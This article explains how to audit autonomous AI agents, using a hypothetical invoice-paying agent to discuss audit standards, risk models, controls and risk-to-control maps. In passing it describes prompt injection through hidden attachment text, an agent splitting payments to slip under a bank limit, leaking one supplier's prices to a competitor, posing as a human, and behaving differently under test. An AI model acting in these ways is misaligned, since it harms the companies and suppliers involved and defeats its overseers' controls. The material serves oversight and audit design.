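# Auditing autonomous AI agents: controls, test coverage and developers' claims

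## What an audit of an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools such as software, accounts or payments, with little human approval between steps. An audit of an agent is an independent examination of a claim about it, such as the claim that the measures meant to limit its actions worked throughout the past year. The auditor compares the claim with stated criteria, gathers evidence and writes a conclusion for people who cannot check the claim themselves. Accountants developed the method for financial statements and later extended it to other matters, such as greenhouse-gas reports and compliance with the law. People have only recently begun to audit AI agents, and they still use the word "audit" for very different kinds of work.

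### The agent and what makes it hard to audit

Definitions of an agent are broad. The *AI Agent Standards Initiative* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes agents as AI "capable of autonomous actions". Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, start from the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which counts as an agent any automated thing that senses and responds to its surroundings and works towards goals. Because even a thermostat arguably fits that definition, they treat agency as a matter of degree, which depends on how loosely people have specified the goal, how directly the system affects the world, how strongly it pursues goals and how far ahead it plans. A program that scores applications for a human decider is low on all four, and an ordinary audit of the model is enough, while a procurement agent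 that reads and matches invoices without waiting for approval is high on all four.

A hypothetical purchasing agent of that kind reads suppliers' invoices, matches them to orders, emails suppliers and releases payments of up to 5,000 dollars. Staff deal with anything larger. The agent handles 10,000 invoices a month. The company that uses it rents the underlying language model from an outside developer.

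The company has delegated authority to this agent. When a clerk pays an invoice, an auditor can ask who approved it, but when the agent pays, the auditor has to trace the approval through a chain that began when a manager gave the agent its instructions and payment credentials. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) treats this "delegated decision chain" as the thing to account for, from the original mandate through the model version, the approval and the payment to the reconciliation of the books. The company needs a record of the decision to prove that someone authorised the payment, and a receipt to prove that the payment went through.

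An agent can also treat the same invoice differently on different days, because language models usually choose their words by drawing from a probability distribution. An auditor of ordinary accounting software can often test a rule once and assume it will keep working until someone changes the program. With an agent, one correct result shows only that it can get the case right.

The risk of error also grows with the number of steps in a task. Suppose that each invoice takes six steps, that the agent gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time, that errors are independent and that any error spoils the result. About 0.6 percent of invoices then go wrong, or 60 a month if the agent handles 10,000. Harm can occur even without a faulty step. A forger might send an invoice that quotes a real order number. The agent matches it to the order, emails the address on the invoice to confirm, gets a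 friendly reply and pays. It had permission for each of these actions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, describes the general problem as safe components in an unsafe assembly. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still contribute to harm once software links it to a long series of tool calls.

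Finally, the agent changes. The developer may replace the model, and the company may rewrite the instructions or connect a new tool. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion accurate on the day of the assessment can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Three parties, criteria and evidence

The main international standard for examining things other than financial statements is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). In auditing, "assurance" means the confidence that an independent examination adds to a claim. Under the standard, every such examination involves at least three parties. The responsible party answers for what is being examined, so here it is the company using the agent. The auditor carries out the examination, and the users rely on the auditor's report. Users might be the company's board or a bank that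 lends to the company. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, describes them as typically the people who receive services, assets or information from the responsible party.

The auditor cannot also be the responsible party, a user or the party that commissions the audit. The responsible party may be one of the users, but not the only one. It may also commission the audit, so the audited company often chooses and pays its auditor.

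The developer of the model has none of the three roles in an audit of the purchasing agent, because it doesn't answer for the company's payments, examine them or rely on the report. But it has much of the information the auditor would want about how the model was built and tested. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has audited that model too. This seems too strong for some claims. If the bank itself rejects any payment above 5,000 dollars, for example, the limit holds whatever model the agent runs on. The conclusion is much harder to dispute for a claim about how the agent will read an unusual invoice.

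Criteria are the benchmarks an auditor measures against. Without them, a conclusion is open to anyone's interpretation, and different criteria can give different answers about the same thing. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one person might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases. Similarly, an auditor could check whether an agent "pays invoices correctly" by counting the payments that match an order and a delivery note, or by counting the payments that suppliers dispute. A 400-dollar overpayment would fail the first test but could pass the second, because the supplier may well not dispute it. "The agent is safe" isn't a usable criterion until somebody specifies which events would make it false.

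Audit evidence is the information the auditor uses to reach a conclusion. Under the IAASB's standards, auditors judge whether there is enough of it (sufficiency) and whether it is relevant and reliable (appropriateness). For the purchasing agent, it might include bank records, orders, the agent's logs, the results of test invoices, interviews with staff and signed statements from management. More evidence of one kind doesn't make up for a missing kind. For example, ten thousand log entries marked "matched to order" are weak evidence that the orders were real.

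The subject of the auditor's conclusion also depends on who did the measuring. In what the IAASB calls an attestation engagement, the company does the measuring and publishes a statement, such as "our payment controls operated effectively from January to June". The auditor then concludes whether the statement is free of material misstatement, meaning errors or omissions big enough to matter to its users. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring as well and reports the result. A company that makes only vague statements about its agents leaves the auditor little to attest. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess AI companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own claims.

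### Evaluations, red teams, certificates and investigations

An evaluation measures something, as when an engineer feeds the purchasing agent 500 test invoices and finds that it matches 97 percent of them correctly. The evaluation becomes part of an audit when an independent person uses it as evidence for or against a stated claim, after asking whether the 500 invoices resemble the real ones and whether the agent tested was the one in use. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation from verification, which means confirming that a specific claim is true, and they call work that involves either one "assessment". They define an audit as a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines records, technologies and claims to provide assurance.

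In a red-team exercise, people try to make the system fail. They might send the purchasing agent forged invoices or hide instructions in an attachment. A success proves that the failure is possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary work. A red team that finds nothing may have been skilled, or it may have lacked time. Brundage and colleagues include red-teaming in their proposal as one of several audit methods, along with interviews and reviews of internal documents.

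Certification is a formal statement that an organisation or product meets a published standard. It is usually based on an audit, but readers see the result and seldom the reasoning. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note that AI developers advertise security credentials such as ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports on a service provider's controls over customers' data. These credentials strengthen confidence in particular technical claims, but the researchers found little evidence that assurance extended to how the companies govern themselves or whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a scheme that grades how independent an audit is. They warn that a high grade on a badly designed audit gives only "well-attested irrelevance", and that the grade doesn't certify a system as safe.

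An audit starts from a claim and looks for events that would contradict it, including events nobody has noticed, whereas an incident investigation starts from a known event and works back to the cause. The event might be a payment of $4,900 to a supplier that doesn't exist. A serious incident is a good reason to reopen an earlier audit.

The IAASB also excludes consulting, where the work is for the client's benefit, and agreed-upon procedures, where an accountant performs the checks that the client listed and reports the facts. The accountant might report, "We recalculated 200 payments and found three duplicates", and leave the reader to decide what that means. Accountants who write such reports should avoid words like "audit" and "assurance", which would suggest a conclusion they haven't reached. The AI field has no such convention yet, and much of what companies call an AI audit would be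 an evaluation or a set of agreed-upon procedures under these definitions.

### Internal and external audit

Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine, but they report to its board so that the managers whose work they test do not control the findings. In accountants' Three Lines Model, they are the third line. In the purchasing agent's company, the first line is the accounts department, which runs the agent and its payment limit. The second is a risk or compliance team that monitors the accounts department's work, and internal audit tests the work of both. An external auditor comes from outside the organisation and reports to people outside it.

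According to Gomez and colleagues, internal audit should have unrestricted access to internal information, and it can return to the same system month after month. But outsiders have good reason to doubt a company's audit of itself, so an external audit is more credible. A company may also outsource its internal audit entirely, so the distinction depends more on whom the auditors report to than on who employs them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many developers have signed, calls for companies to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance but doesn't specify who should perform it.

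Gomez and colleagues also compare how quickly audit findings go out of date. Findings about a model's behaviour do so fastest, because new models and new ways of attacking them keep appearing. Findings about the surrounding systems, such as access rights and logging, last longer, and findings about who may approve or stop which actions last longest. For the purchasing agent, a test of how the model reads invoices may need repeating after every update, while a check on who can raise the payment limit could stay valid for a year.

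### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors usually give one of two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor states a positive opinion, such as that the controls operated effectively during the period. Limited assurance is meaningfully lower, and the auditor states only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the company's statement is materially wrong.

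Limited and reasonable assurance differ in the work the auditor does. For limited assurance on the purchasing agent, an auditor might interview the accounts staff, compare monthly payment totals and follow up anything odd. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would probably also submit invoices above the payment limit to see how the agent handles them, trace a larger sample of payments back to orders and deliveries, and get confirmations directly from the bank and suppliers.

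The IAASB says that auditors cannot ordinarily quantify the level of assurance, whether reasonable or limited. It allows limited assurance to range from just above "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable assurance. Two limited-assurance reports on similar agents can therefore rest on very different amounts of work, so each report has to summarise the auditor's procedures. An auditor who set out to give reasonable assurance but could not get the evidence is not allowed to switch to limited assurance for that reason.

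Even reasonable assurance leaves room for error, because auditors test samples, controls have inherent limits, and most evidence is persuasive but not conclusive. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest corresponds to limited assurance and the next to reasonable assurance. The upper two aim to rule out deliberate deception by the company, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged them not yet feasible.

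### Audit risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor gives a clean conclusion when the claim is materially wrong. Textbooks split it into three factors, and AccountingTools' *Audit risk model definition* gives the usual equation:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that something material goes wrong, before taking controls into account. Control risk is the chance that the controls fail to prevent it or catch it in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own procedures also miss it. *AS 1101*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees audits of US public companies, describes audit risk only as "a function of" these components. The IAASB treats the whole assessment as a matter of judgment rather than precise measurement. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

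Suppose the company states that its agent paid no material amount last year on invoices it did not owe. The auditor puts inherent risk at 60 percent and wants audit risk no higher than 5 percent. How much the auditor's own checks may miss then depends on the controls:

| What the auditor finds about the controls | Control risk | Inherent × control risk | Highest acceptable detection risk |
|---|---|---|---|
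| They work well | 25% | 15% | 33% |
| They lapse fairly often | 50% | 30% | 17% |
| The auditor has not tested them | 100% | 60% | 8% |

If an error rate of one payment in a hundred counted as material, and the auditor recognised every wrong payment in the sample, these ceilings would require random samples of about 110, 179 and 248 payments. Weak controls make an audit longer but not impossible, because the auditor can compensate by lowering detection risk, the only factor the auditor sets.

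An agent's inherent risk grows with its authority and the volume of work it handles. The purchasing agent could in principle release 50 million dollars a month (10,000 invoices at 5,000 dollars each), and every new permission adds to what can go wrong. Control risk is the chance that the payment limit, the matching rules and any remaining human review fail to prevent or catch an error, including one the agent reaches by a route those controls don't cover. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's samples and tests miss a problem, and it rises if the test cases differ from real work or if the agent behaves differently under test.

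The model has two weaknesses here. First, multiplying the factors is valid only if each is conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed. If the company's fraud filter and the auditor's checking tool run on the same language model, a forged invoice that gets past one is more likely to get past the other, and a detection risk estimated from ordinary errors will be too low. Second, many audits of agents examine the controls rather than the payments. The IAASB notes that control risk is a less useful concept when the claim is about whether a control works, since the auditor is then directly measuring what the equation takes as an input.

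So the purchasing agent's auditor can use the arithmetic to decide how closely to look, but not where. Deciding where requires answering three more specific questions. Does each risk, from duplicate invoices to forged suppliers, have a control that would deal with it? Which of the agent's permissions and situations did the tests exercise? How much of the answer to either question depends on the developer's claims about a model whose internals the company has never seen?

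## What counts as a control over an agent

A control over an agent is a measure that prevents, detects or corrects a specified unwanted event. Companies often use looser terms, such as "guardrails" or "human oversight". An auditor can't test these until someone specifies which event the measure addresses, what triggers the measure, what it does, who owns it and what record it leaves.

For the purchasing agent's payment limit, the event is a payment above 5,000 dollars that no member of staff has approved. The trigger is a payment instruction that reaches the bank from the agent's account, and the bank rejects any instruction above the limit. The company's treasurer owns the limit and is the only person who can change it. The record is the bank's log of rejected instructions. Without that log, an auditor could still search for payments above 5,000 dollars, but finding none wouldn't show whether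 the limit had stopped any or the agent had never tried to make one.

### Types of control, and two ways for a control to fail

Preventive controls stop the event from happening, as the bank's limit does. Detective controls find it afterwards, for example by comparing each night's payments with delivery notes. Corrective controls reduce or repair the damage, for example by freezing the agent's credentials and asking the bank to recall the money. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the rulebook for US government managers, emphasizes prevention. The speed of agents is a good reason to do the same with them. At 10,000 invoices a month, the purchasing agent pays about 14 an hour around the clock, so an error that starts on Friday night could affect more than 600 payments before anyone reads a report on Monday.

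Design effectiveness is whether a control would deal with the risk if it worked as described, and operating effectiveness is whether it did work as described throughout the period examined. Suppose a company looks for duplicate invoices by comparing invoice numbers. If a supplier sends the same bill twice under different numbers, the company pays twice even though the check worked as described, so the design is ineffective. A check that also compared suppliers, amounts and dates would be better designed, but it wouldn't have operated effectively if an engineer had switched it off for nine days in March.

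Some controls fail on design because they are too coarse. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing internal control over financial reporting, auditors consider whether a control is precise enough to catch the error in question. If the average invoice is 800 dollars, the agent pays out about 8 million dollars a month. A forged invoice for 4,900 dollars would add 0.06 percent to that total, so a finance director who reviews monthly totals wouldn't notice it.

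A year without losses doesn't prove that the controls work. Under AS 2201, a company can have a material weakness in its controls even when its accounts contain no material error. The purchasing agent may have paid no forged invoices because nobody sent any.

The auditor's opinion under AS 2201 also covers the controls as of a single date, usually the end of the financial year. That may be enough for readers of year-end accounts, but it is much less useful to a bank that wants to know how an agent behaved over a year in which the developer replaced the model twice.

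### COSO's framework

Under AS 2201, the auditor has to use the same recognised control framework as the company's management. The best-known is *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* (2013), from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). It has five components, which COSO divides into 17 principles. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) applies the framework to systems that generate text, images or code, including agents.

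The control environment is the setting in which people work, including who has authority and who answers for mistakes. COSO wants each AI tool to have a named owner who has the power to change it. Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong, and COSO wants companies to repeat it before a vendor's change affects operations. Control activities are the measures themselves, such as the payment limit. Information and communication covers the records people need, including prompts, inputs, outputs and model versions. Monitoring activities check whether all of this still works.

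Most controls in this section's narrow sense are control activities or monitoring. The control environment matters too, but AS 2201 describes many of its effects as indirect. For example, a board that takes fraud seriously won't stop a particular forged invoice, but its attitude may be why someone set up a check that does.

COSO also sorts uses of generative AI into eight capabilities and lists controls and metrics for each. It describes the controls as minimum expectations and the metrics as illustrative. The table gives a selection.

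| Capability | Examples of expected controls | Example of a metric |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Human review of low-confidence fields; two reviewers for new document templates | Accuracy of each field, by template |
| Data transformation and integration | Automated tests for every rule; formal approval of changes | Transformation error rate |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | A validated confidence threshold for automatic posting; several approvers for a change of settings | Reversal and override rates |
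| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Simulation of routing changes before they go live | Conflicts between duties that different people should hold |
| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Sources for all material outputs; tests of forecasts against past data | Average forecast error |
| Monitoring and continuous review | Two people to approve changes in detection rules; expiry dates for rules that silence alerts | Time to detect and time to close a case |
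| Knowledge retrieval and summarisation | Human review of summaries for strategic or external use | Share of summaries that reviewers correct |
| Human–AI collaboration | Filters on prompts; verification before an output enters official records | Data leaks |

The purchasing agent uses at least three of these capabilities, because it extracts data from invoices, processes transactions and carries out a workflow. COSO cites matching supplier invoices to purchase orders as an example of transaction processing.

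The metrics are hard to interpret because COSO sets no target values for them and a good result can hide a failing control. If staff override only one of the agent's matches in 10,000 invoices, that could mean the agent is very accurate or that staff have stopped checking. Confidence thresholds can also miss fraud, because they send a person the invoices that the agent matches with low confidence, and a competent forger writes an invoice that is easy to match.

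COSO suggests that "control failure" may need a new definition, because generative AI is probabilistic. A company would set tolerances for several measures, such as accuracy and data leakage, instead of recording a pass or a fail. This makes sense for reading invoices, because a tolerance of 0.1 percent would allow ten misread invoices a month, which staff could probably correct. But a single unapproved payment of 50,000 dollars means that the bank's limit has failed, so a tolerance makes no sense for that control.

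KPMG (2026) treats COSO's formal frameworks as authoritative and guidance like this as help in applying them. Firmer rules don't seem imminent. Thomson Reuters reported that Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told a conference in June 2026 that it would be hard to write anything prescriptive while AI was changing so quickly. He pointed companies to COSO's framework and the commission's existing guidance.

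### The argument that internal control assumes people

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, made company officers answerable for internal control. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify the company's financial reports and their evaluation of its controls. Section 404 requires management to assess internal control over financial reporting every year. At larger listed companies, the external auditor must also give an opinion on it.

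In a paper on these two sections, Alex Li writes that they rest on the assumptions that people design, operate and monitor controls, that an auditor can identify the people who operate them and hold them to account, and that the steps of a control are deterministic, observable and reproducible. Li then looks for properties of autonomous agents that violate these assumptions and finds six structural gaps. Li's main conclusion is that a chief executive who certifies that controls give reasonable assurance cannot meaningfully evaluate a process whose decision logic is neither transparent nor reproducible. Li calls this "epistemic opacity" in the chain of certification.

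Suppose the purchasing agent also decides whether each invoice is for a repair, which reduces this year's profit, or for equipment, whose cost the company spreads over several years. An auditor asks why a 4,000-dollar pump was recorded as a repair. A clerk who made this decision could explain it and would probably make it again. The agent can also give an explanation, but it may not describe what led to the decision, and the agent may classify the pump as equipment on the next run.

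Li's argument about determinism seems overstated. Controls that people operate have never been deterministic. The American Institute of CPAs' standard *An Audit of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) describes internal control as a process that depends on human diligence and is subject to lapses of judgment. Auditors therefore test samples of a clerk's work, and they can sample an agent's work too. A later version of Li's paper is more cautious. The earlier summary required steps to be deterministic and reproducible, while the later one refers to evidence that an auditor can reconstruct and says that the certification "may be" weakened. Reconstruction is easier than reproduction. If the company keeps the invoice, the prompt, the model version and every tool call, an auditor can establish what the agent did with the pump without having it repeat the action.

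The assumption about identifiable people is harder to replace. Compliance Week points out that escalation procedures rely on having a specific person or role to question and hold accountable. A company can name an owner for the agent, as COSO recommends, but the owner didn't make the decision about the pump and may know no more about it than the auditor does.

Agents can also undo the separation of duties, the rule that nobody should both set up a payment and approve it. PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* asks whether companies check for this separation across a whole chain of transactions or only for each identity within each system. An agent that adds a supplier in one system and pays it in another may pass both systems' checks. In many accounts departments, one person matches invoices to orders as a check on the person who pays them. Even an ordinary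 purchasing agent does both, so the matching still happens but is no longer an independent check on the payment.

### What fixed permissions and coded workflows restore

Data Protection Report, a law blog, answers one such argument by saying that companies don't have to give agents so much freedom. It was responding to an AI security vendor that described agents as having no fixed set of behaviours, calling software outside any predefined workflow and choosing their tools as they go. The blog treats these traits as signs of bad design. It says ordinary code, which does the same thing every time, should define success and failure, fix the workflow and control which tools the agent can use. It compares this to modern airliners, whose control systems resist a pilot's unsafe manoeuvres but leave room for judgment within safe limits.

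Much of this would work for the purchasing agent. The language model could read the invoice and propose a match, while ordinary code looked up the supplier's email address and bank account in the company's own supplier file. A forger who put a false email address on an invoice would then not receive the agent's request for confirmation. An auditor could test the lookup code like any other accounting software. COSO similarly advises companies to ask whether a use needs generative AI, since simpler automation is sometimes more reliable.

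But fixed permissions do little to control combinations of actions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a database and send email. Both permissions are reasonable, but together they let the agent send confidential data to an outsider. Ordinary access control can't distinguish this from harmless use because it doesn't take account of the agent's earlier actions. The purchasing agent needs to read every supplier's prices and to email suppliers, so it could send one supplier's prices to a competitor without exceeding its permissions.

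Kaptein and colleagues propose a check that runs outside the agent before each action. It estimates the probability that the action would break a policy, based on which agent is acting, what it has done so far in the task, what it proposes to do next and the state of the organisation. For the purchasing agent, a policy might block any email to one supplier after the agent has opened another supplier's price list in the same task. The check would have an event, a trigger, an action and a record, so it would be a full control once somebody owned it. The proposal is conceptual, and they report no experiments. Somebody also has to think of a dangerous sequence of actions before writing a policy against it.

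For narrow jobs such as paying invoices, the reply therefore answers much of Li's argument. It is less convincing when a company wants an agent because nobody can specify the workflow in advance. Moving more of the work into fixed code makes the agent easier to audit, but it also leaves the agent doing less that ordinary software couldn't do.

### Five hard cases

The definition is harder to apply to some of the measures that companies rely on. A useful test is whether the measure would still work if the agent did something the company did not intend, either through error or because an attacker had manipulated it.

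#### An instruction in the prompt

The purchasing agent's instructions include the sentence "Never pay an invoice without a delivery note." The instruction is clear enough about which event it forbids, but it fails whenever the agent doesn't follow it. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that prompts make violations less likely but don't enforce anything.

An auditor can still measure how much less likely wrong payments become. Suppose the auditor submits 200 test invoices without delivery notes and the agent pays three of them, or 1.5 percent. If 300 real invoices a month arrive without a note, the company should expect four or five wrong payments a month. This estimate applies only to invoices like those in the test. An attacker may succeed far more often by hiding text in an attachment that tells the agent the delivery note is on file.

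An auditor can reasonably treat the instruction as lowering inherent risk, and then look for a control behind it. COSO's advice to keep prompts under version history and approval describes a control, but over a different event, someone changing the instructions without permission. The auditor can test that control by comparing the prompt in use with the last approved version.

#### A trained refusal

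The developer has trained the underlying model to refuse to help with fraud, and the agent sometimes declines to pay an invoice because it looks fraudulent. This may well prevent losses. But the company using the agent didn't specify what triggers the refusal and can't adjust it, and only the developer could repair it. The refusal also depends on the model recognising fraud, so it fails if a forged invoice looks ordinary.

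Kaptein and colleagues describe checks inside an agent's own software as self-regulation, because nobody can audit, update or enforce them independently of the agent. They mean filters and self-criticism steps, but the point applies even more strongly to the model's own refusals. An auditor can send the agent suspicious and honest invoices and count how many of each it refuses, but the result applies only to the version of the model tested.

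#### A payment limit enforced by the bank

The bank's payment limit is the clearest control of the five because it doesn't depend on the agent. The auditor can submit a payment of 5,001 dollars and see whether the bank rejects it. The auditor should also get written confirmation of the limit from the bank and a list of every change to it during the year, and find out whether the agent's credentials work on any account without a limit. BDO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an accounting firm's guidance on IT audits, adds an easily forgotten check of whether the company's regular reviews of user access include its agents, which may connect through a programming interface and never log in as a person would.

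The limit is a strong control only against a single payment that exceeds it. If the agent splits a 12,000-dollar invoice into three payments of 4,000 dollars, the bank will accept all three. A daily cap for each supplier would catch this particular case if the bank offered one.

#### An approver who reads only the agent's summary

Staff have to approve invoices above 5,000 dollars, and the agent writes a one-paragraph summary of each for them. This control is weaker than it looks, even though a person outside the agent makes the decision. If the agent overlooks a changed bank account number, the summary will leave it out and the approver will have no reason to object.

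Under COSO's definition of "AI reliance", a company relies on AI when the evidence that a control works depends on the AI's output. This is the case when a manager approves a match after seeing only what the AI produced, but not when the manager repeats the match from the original documents. Kaptein and colleagues add that approvers may face too many requests to give each one real attention, and that the agent may have broken a rule before the request reaches them.

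An auditor can test the approver by planting errors. For example, the auditor could create 40 test cases in which the summary omits a discrepancy that is plain on the invoice, then count how many the approver stops. This test is unnecessary if approvers can't open the invoice, because the design can't work. Otherwise, the auditor may be able to check in the system's logs whether approvers open it. A company could repair the control by showing approvers the original invoice beside bank details from its own supplier file, but probably not by giving the approval to a second AI model that misses the same errors.

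#### A monitor that reports after payment

Every night a program compares the bank's record of payments with the supplier file and reports any payment to an unknown account. This control works even if the agent misbehaves, provided the program gets its payment data from the bank and the agent can't edit the supplier file. If the program reads the agent's log instead, it will miss any payment the agent records wrongly.

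Whether detection comes soon enough depends on the event. AS 2201 concerns errors in financial statements, and if a monitor finds a false payment on Tuesday, the accountants have plenty of time to correct the books before the quarter ends. But Tuesday may be too late to protect the company's cash, because the agent pays about 330 invoices a day at up to 5,000 dollars each. In the worst case, more than 1.6 million dollars could leave before the first report. Data Protection Report calls detection after the fact "the wrong layer to lean on", which is right about the cash but too harsh about the accounts.

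To test the monitor, an auditor could arrange a small payment to an account that the company owns but has left out of the supplier file. The auditor would record how long the alert took to appear and how long somebody then took to act on it. The auditor could also read old alerts. If the monitor reported 90 payments last year and nobody followed up 60 of them, the company had no corrective control for those 60, even though the monitor worked every night.

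## How risks are mapped to controls

A risk-to-control map is a table that links each risk on a company's list to the controls meant to address it and to the tests of those controls. An auditor needs one because even a perfect control covers only the event it was designed for. For example, a bank may reject every payment above 5,000 dollars while the agent pays hundreds of smaller invoices twice. With a map, the auditor can see which risks would remain even if every control worked.

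### Making the map

The company starts with an inventory of the agent, its tools, its credentials and the data it can reach. The purchasing agent can read the invoice mailbox, send email, look up orders and supplier records, and instruct the bank. The inventory should record what each credential permits, because that is often more than the job requires. Suppose the engineers gave the agent an old database account to look up suppliers' bank details, and the account also lets it change them. The agent's instructions don't mention this, so whoever compiles the inventory would need to check the account's permissions in the database to find it.

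Shared accounts make the inventory less useful. If the agent and a reporting program use the same account, nobody can tell from the database's records which of them changed a supplier's details. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST has proposed that companies treat agents as identifiable entities rather than as anonymous automation with shared credentials.

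Next, the company writes risk scenarios. Each should be specific enough to design a control for, such as "the agent emails one supplier's prices to a competitor" rather than "data leak". It should also include the cause, because a control may work against one cause and not another. A supplier might hide a request for a rival's prices in an attachment, or the agent might quote the rival's price on its own initiative to win a discount. A filter that removes hidden instructions would help only in the first case. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of an agent risk with no attacker, in which an agent starts contacting suppliers, negotiates aggressively and poses as a human without permission.

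In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies defined a "control incident" in guidance for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the term covers incidents in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. An unauthorised payment can qualify, but not if an attacker's hidden prompt caused it, because the agencies treat that action as instructed.

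The company then estimates how likely and how serious each scenario is. The agencies advise organisations to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. So even if no clerk has misused a spare permission in the supplier database in ten years, the agent's power to change bank details is more likely to cause trouble than that record suggests.

Finally, the company adds the controls, an owner for each, the latest test and the risk that remains when the control works as described. Six rows of the purchasing agent's map might look like this:

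| Risk scenario | Control | Owner | Latest test | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays more than 5,000 dollars without approval | The bank rejects the payment | Treasurer | The bank rejected a payment of 5,001 dollars | The agent splits a large invoice |
| A supplier sends the same bill under two numbers and the agent pays both | Software compares supplier, amount and date with earlier payments | Head of accounts | The software stopped 47 of 50 duplicates | About six duplicates a month |
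| A forged invoice gives a false bank account | Payment software pays only accounts in the supplier file | Purchasing manager | The software blocked 30 of 30 forged invoices | A false entry in the supplier file |
| The agent pays a supplier that doesn't exist | The same rule, and a nightly report of payments to accounts outside the file | Purchasing manager | The software blocked 30 of 30 payments; nobody tested the report | A false entry in the supplier file |
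| The agent pays for goods that never arrived | A nightly program compares payments with delivery notes | Warehouse manager | None | Unknown |
| The agent emails one supplier's prices to a competitor | None | None | None | The whole risk |

In the test, the software missed 3 of 50 duplicates, or 6 percent. If 100 such duplicates arrive each month, the agent will pay about six of them. At an average of 800 dollars each, that costs about 4,800 dollars a month until somebody recovers the money. The head of accounts can compare this loss with the price of a better check and either buy one or accept the loss in writing.

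### Faults an auditor looks for

The price emails are a risk with no control. The company may have decided that the risk is too small to be worth controlling, but then the map should name the manager who accepted it. When a row lists neither a control nor a manager, usually nobody has decided whether to accept the risk.

The comparison with delivery notes is an untested control. The warehouse manager may be right that the program runs every night, but the auditor has no evidence that it would catch a missing delivery. The remaining risk is therefore unknown and may not be low. Planting a small payment without a delivery note would be an easy way to test the control.

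The same control covers both forged invoices and suppliers that don't exist. That can be reasonable, since one good control is often better than three weak ones. But the payment rule and the nightly report both depend on the supplier file, and the inventory showed that the agent can change that file. Both rows would have looked fine without this finding. If a forger persuades the agent to "update" a supplier's bank details, the payment software will accept the new account and the report will leave it out. The company can fix this by removing the agent's permission to edit the file.

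The company built the table from its risks, so the table omits any control that isn't tied to one. To find such controls, an auditor has to start from a list of the controls in operation and look for the risk behind each. For example, the IT department might send managers a monthly report on how quickly the agent processes invoices, even though the report addresses none of the listed risks. The report may be useless, or it may have been created for a risk that somebody once knew about, such as penalties for late payment, but that the company forgot to list.

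A filled cell can also contain a control that is a poor match for the risk. For example, "staff training" may be listed beside "a forged invoice gives a false bank account", even though the agent pays most invoices without any staff involved. For each row, the auditor has to trace step by step what would happen if the event occurred.

### Starting from a catalogue of controls

A company that writes its own list will mostly include what its staff already worry about, and a general catalogue can supply the rest. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes one from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit computer security organisation. Version 1.1 contains 247 control objectives in 18 domains, up from 243 objectives in the first version. For each objective, the Alliance records which party is responsible for it, which stage of the system's life it concerns and which threats it addresses.

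The ownership column is useful for the purchasing agent because the company doesn't control the whole system. The Alliance distinguishes five roles, including the model provider, the application provider and the customer. The developer is responsible for protecting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the company for limiting the agent's bank credentials. Without this division, a map might list a control that the company can't operate.

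The catalogue is broad but not especially focused on agents. It includes the Alliance's whole set of controls for cloud computing, so many of its objectives concern matters like data centres, encryption and business continuity. Bregkou reports that AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, fully covers 70 of the 247 objectives, partly covers 73 and doesn't cover 104. Of those 104, 97 are left to other certificates by design because they concern ordinary infrastructure. The other seven are specific to AI, such as tests of how a company responds to AI incidents.

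This comparison starts from the Cloud Security Alliance's own objectives, so it can show what AIUC-1 lacks but not which agent risks are missing from the Alliance's catalogue. Some may be missing, since the Alliance is adding an annex on loss of human oversight and uncontrolled system behaviour, in phases from June 2026 to December 2027.

A catalogue's objectives can also be too general to test. The entire objective for agents' boundaries is "Establish security boundaries for agents." An auditor following the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) checks whether the customer has a policy on agents, trains its employees, approves agent tools after a risk assessment, monitors their use and asks vendors for documentation. The auditor could complete all five checks without asking the agent to do something forbidden. The guidelines call for red-team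 exercises on agents that exceed their proper authority, but under a separate objective about checking outputs. A company that mapped the risk "the agent pays without approval" to the boundary objective alone could therefore fill in the whole row for that risk without any evidence about whether the boundary works.

### Starting from risks or capabilities

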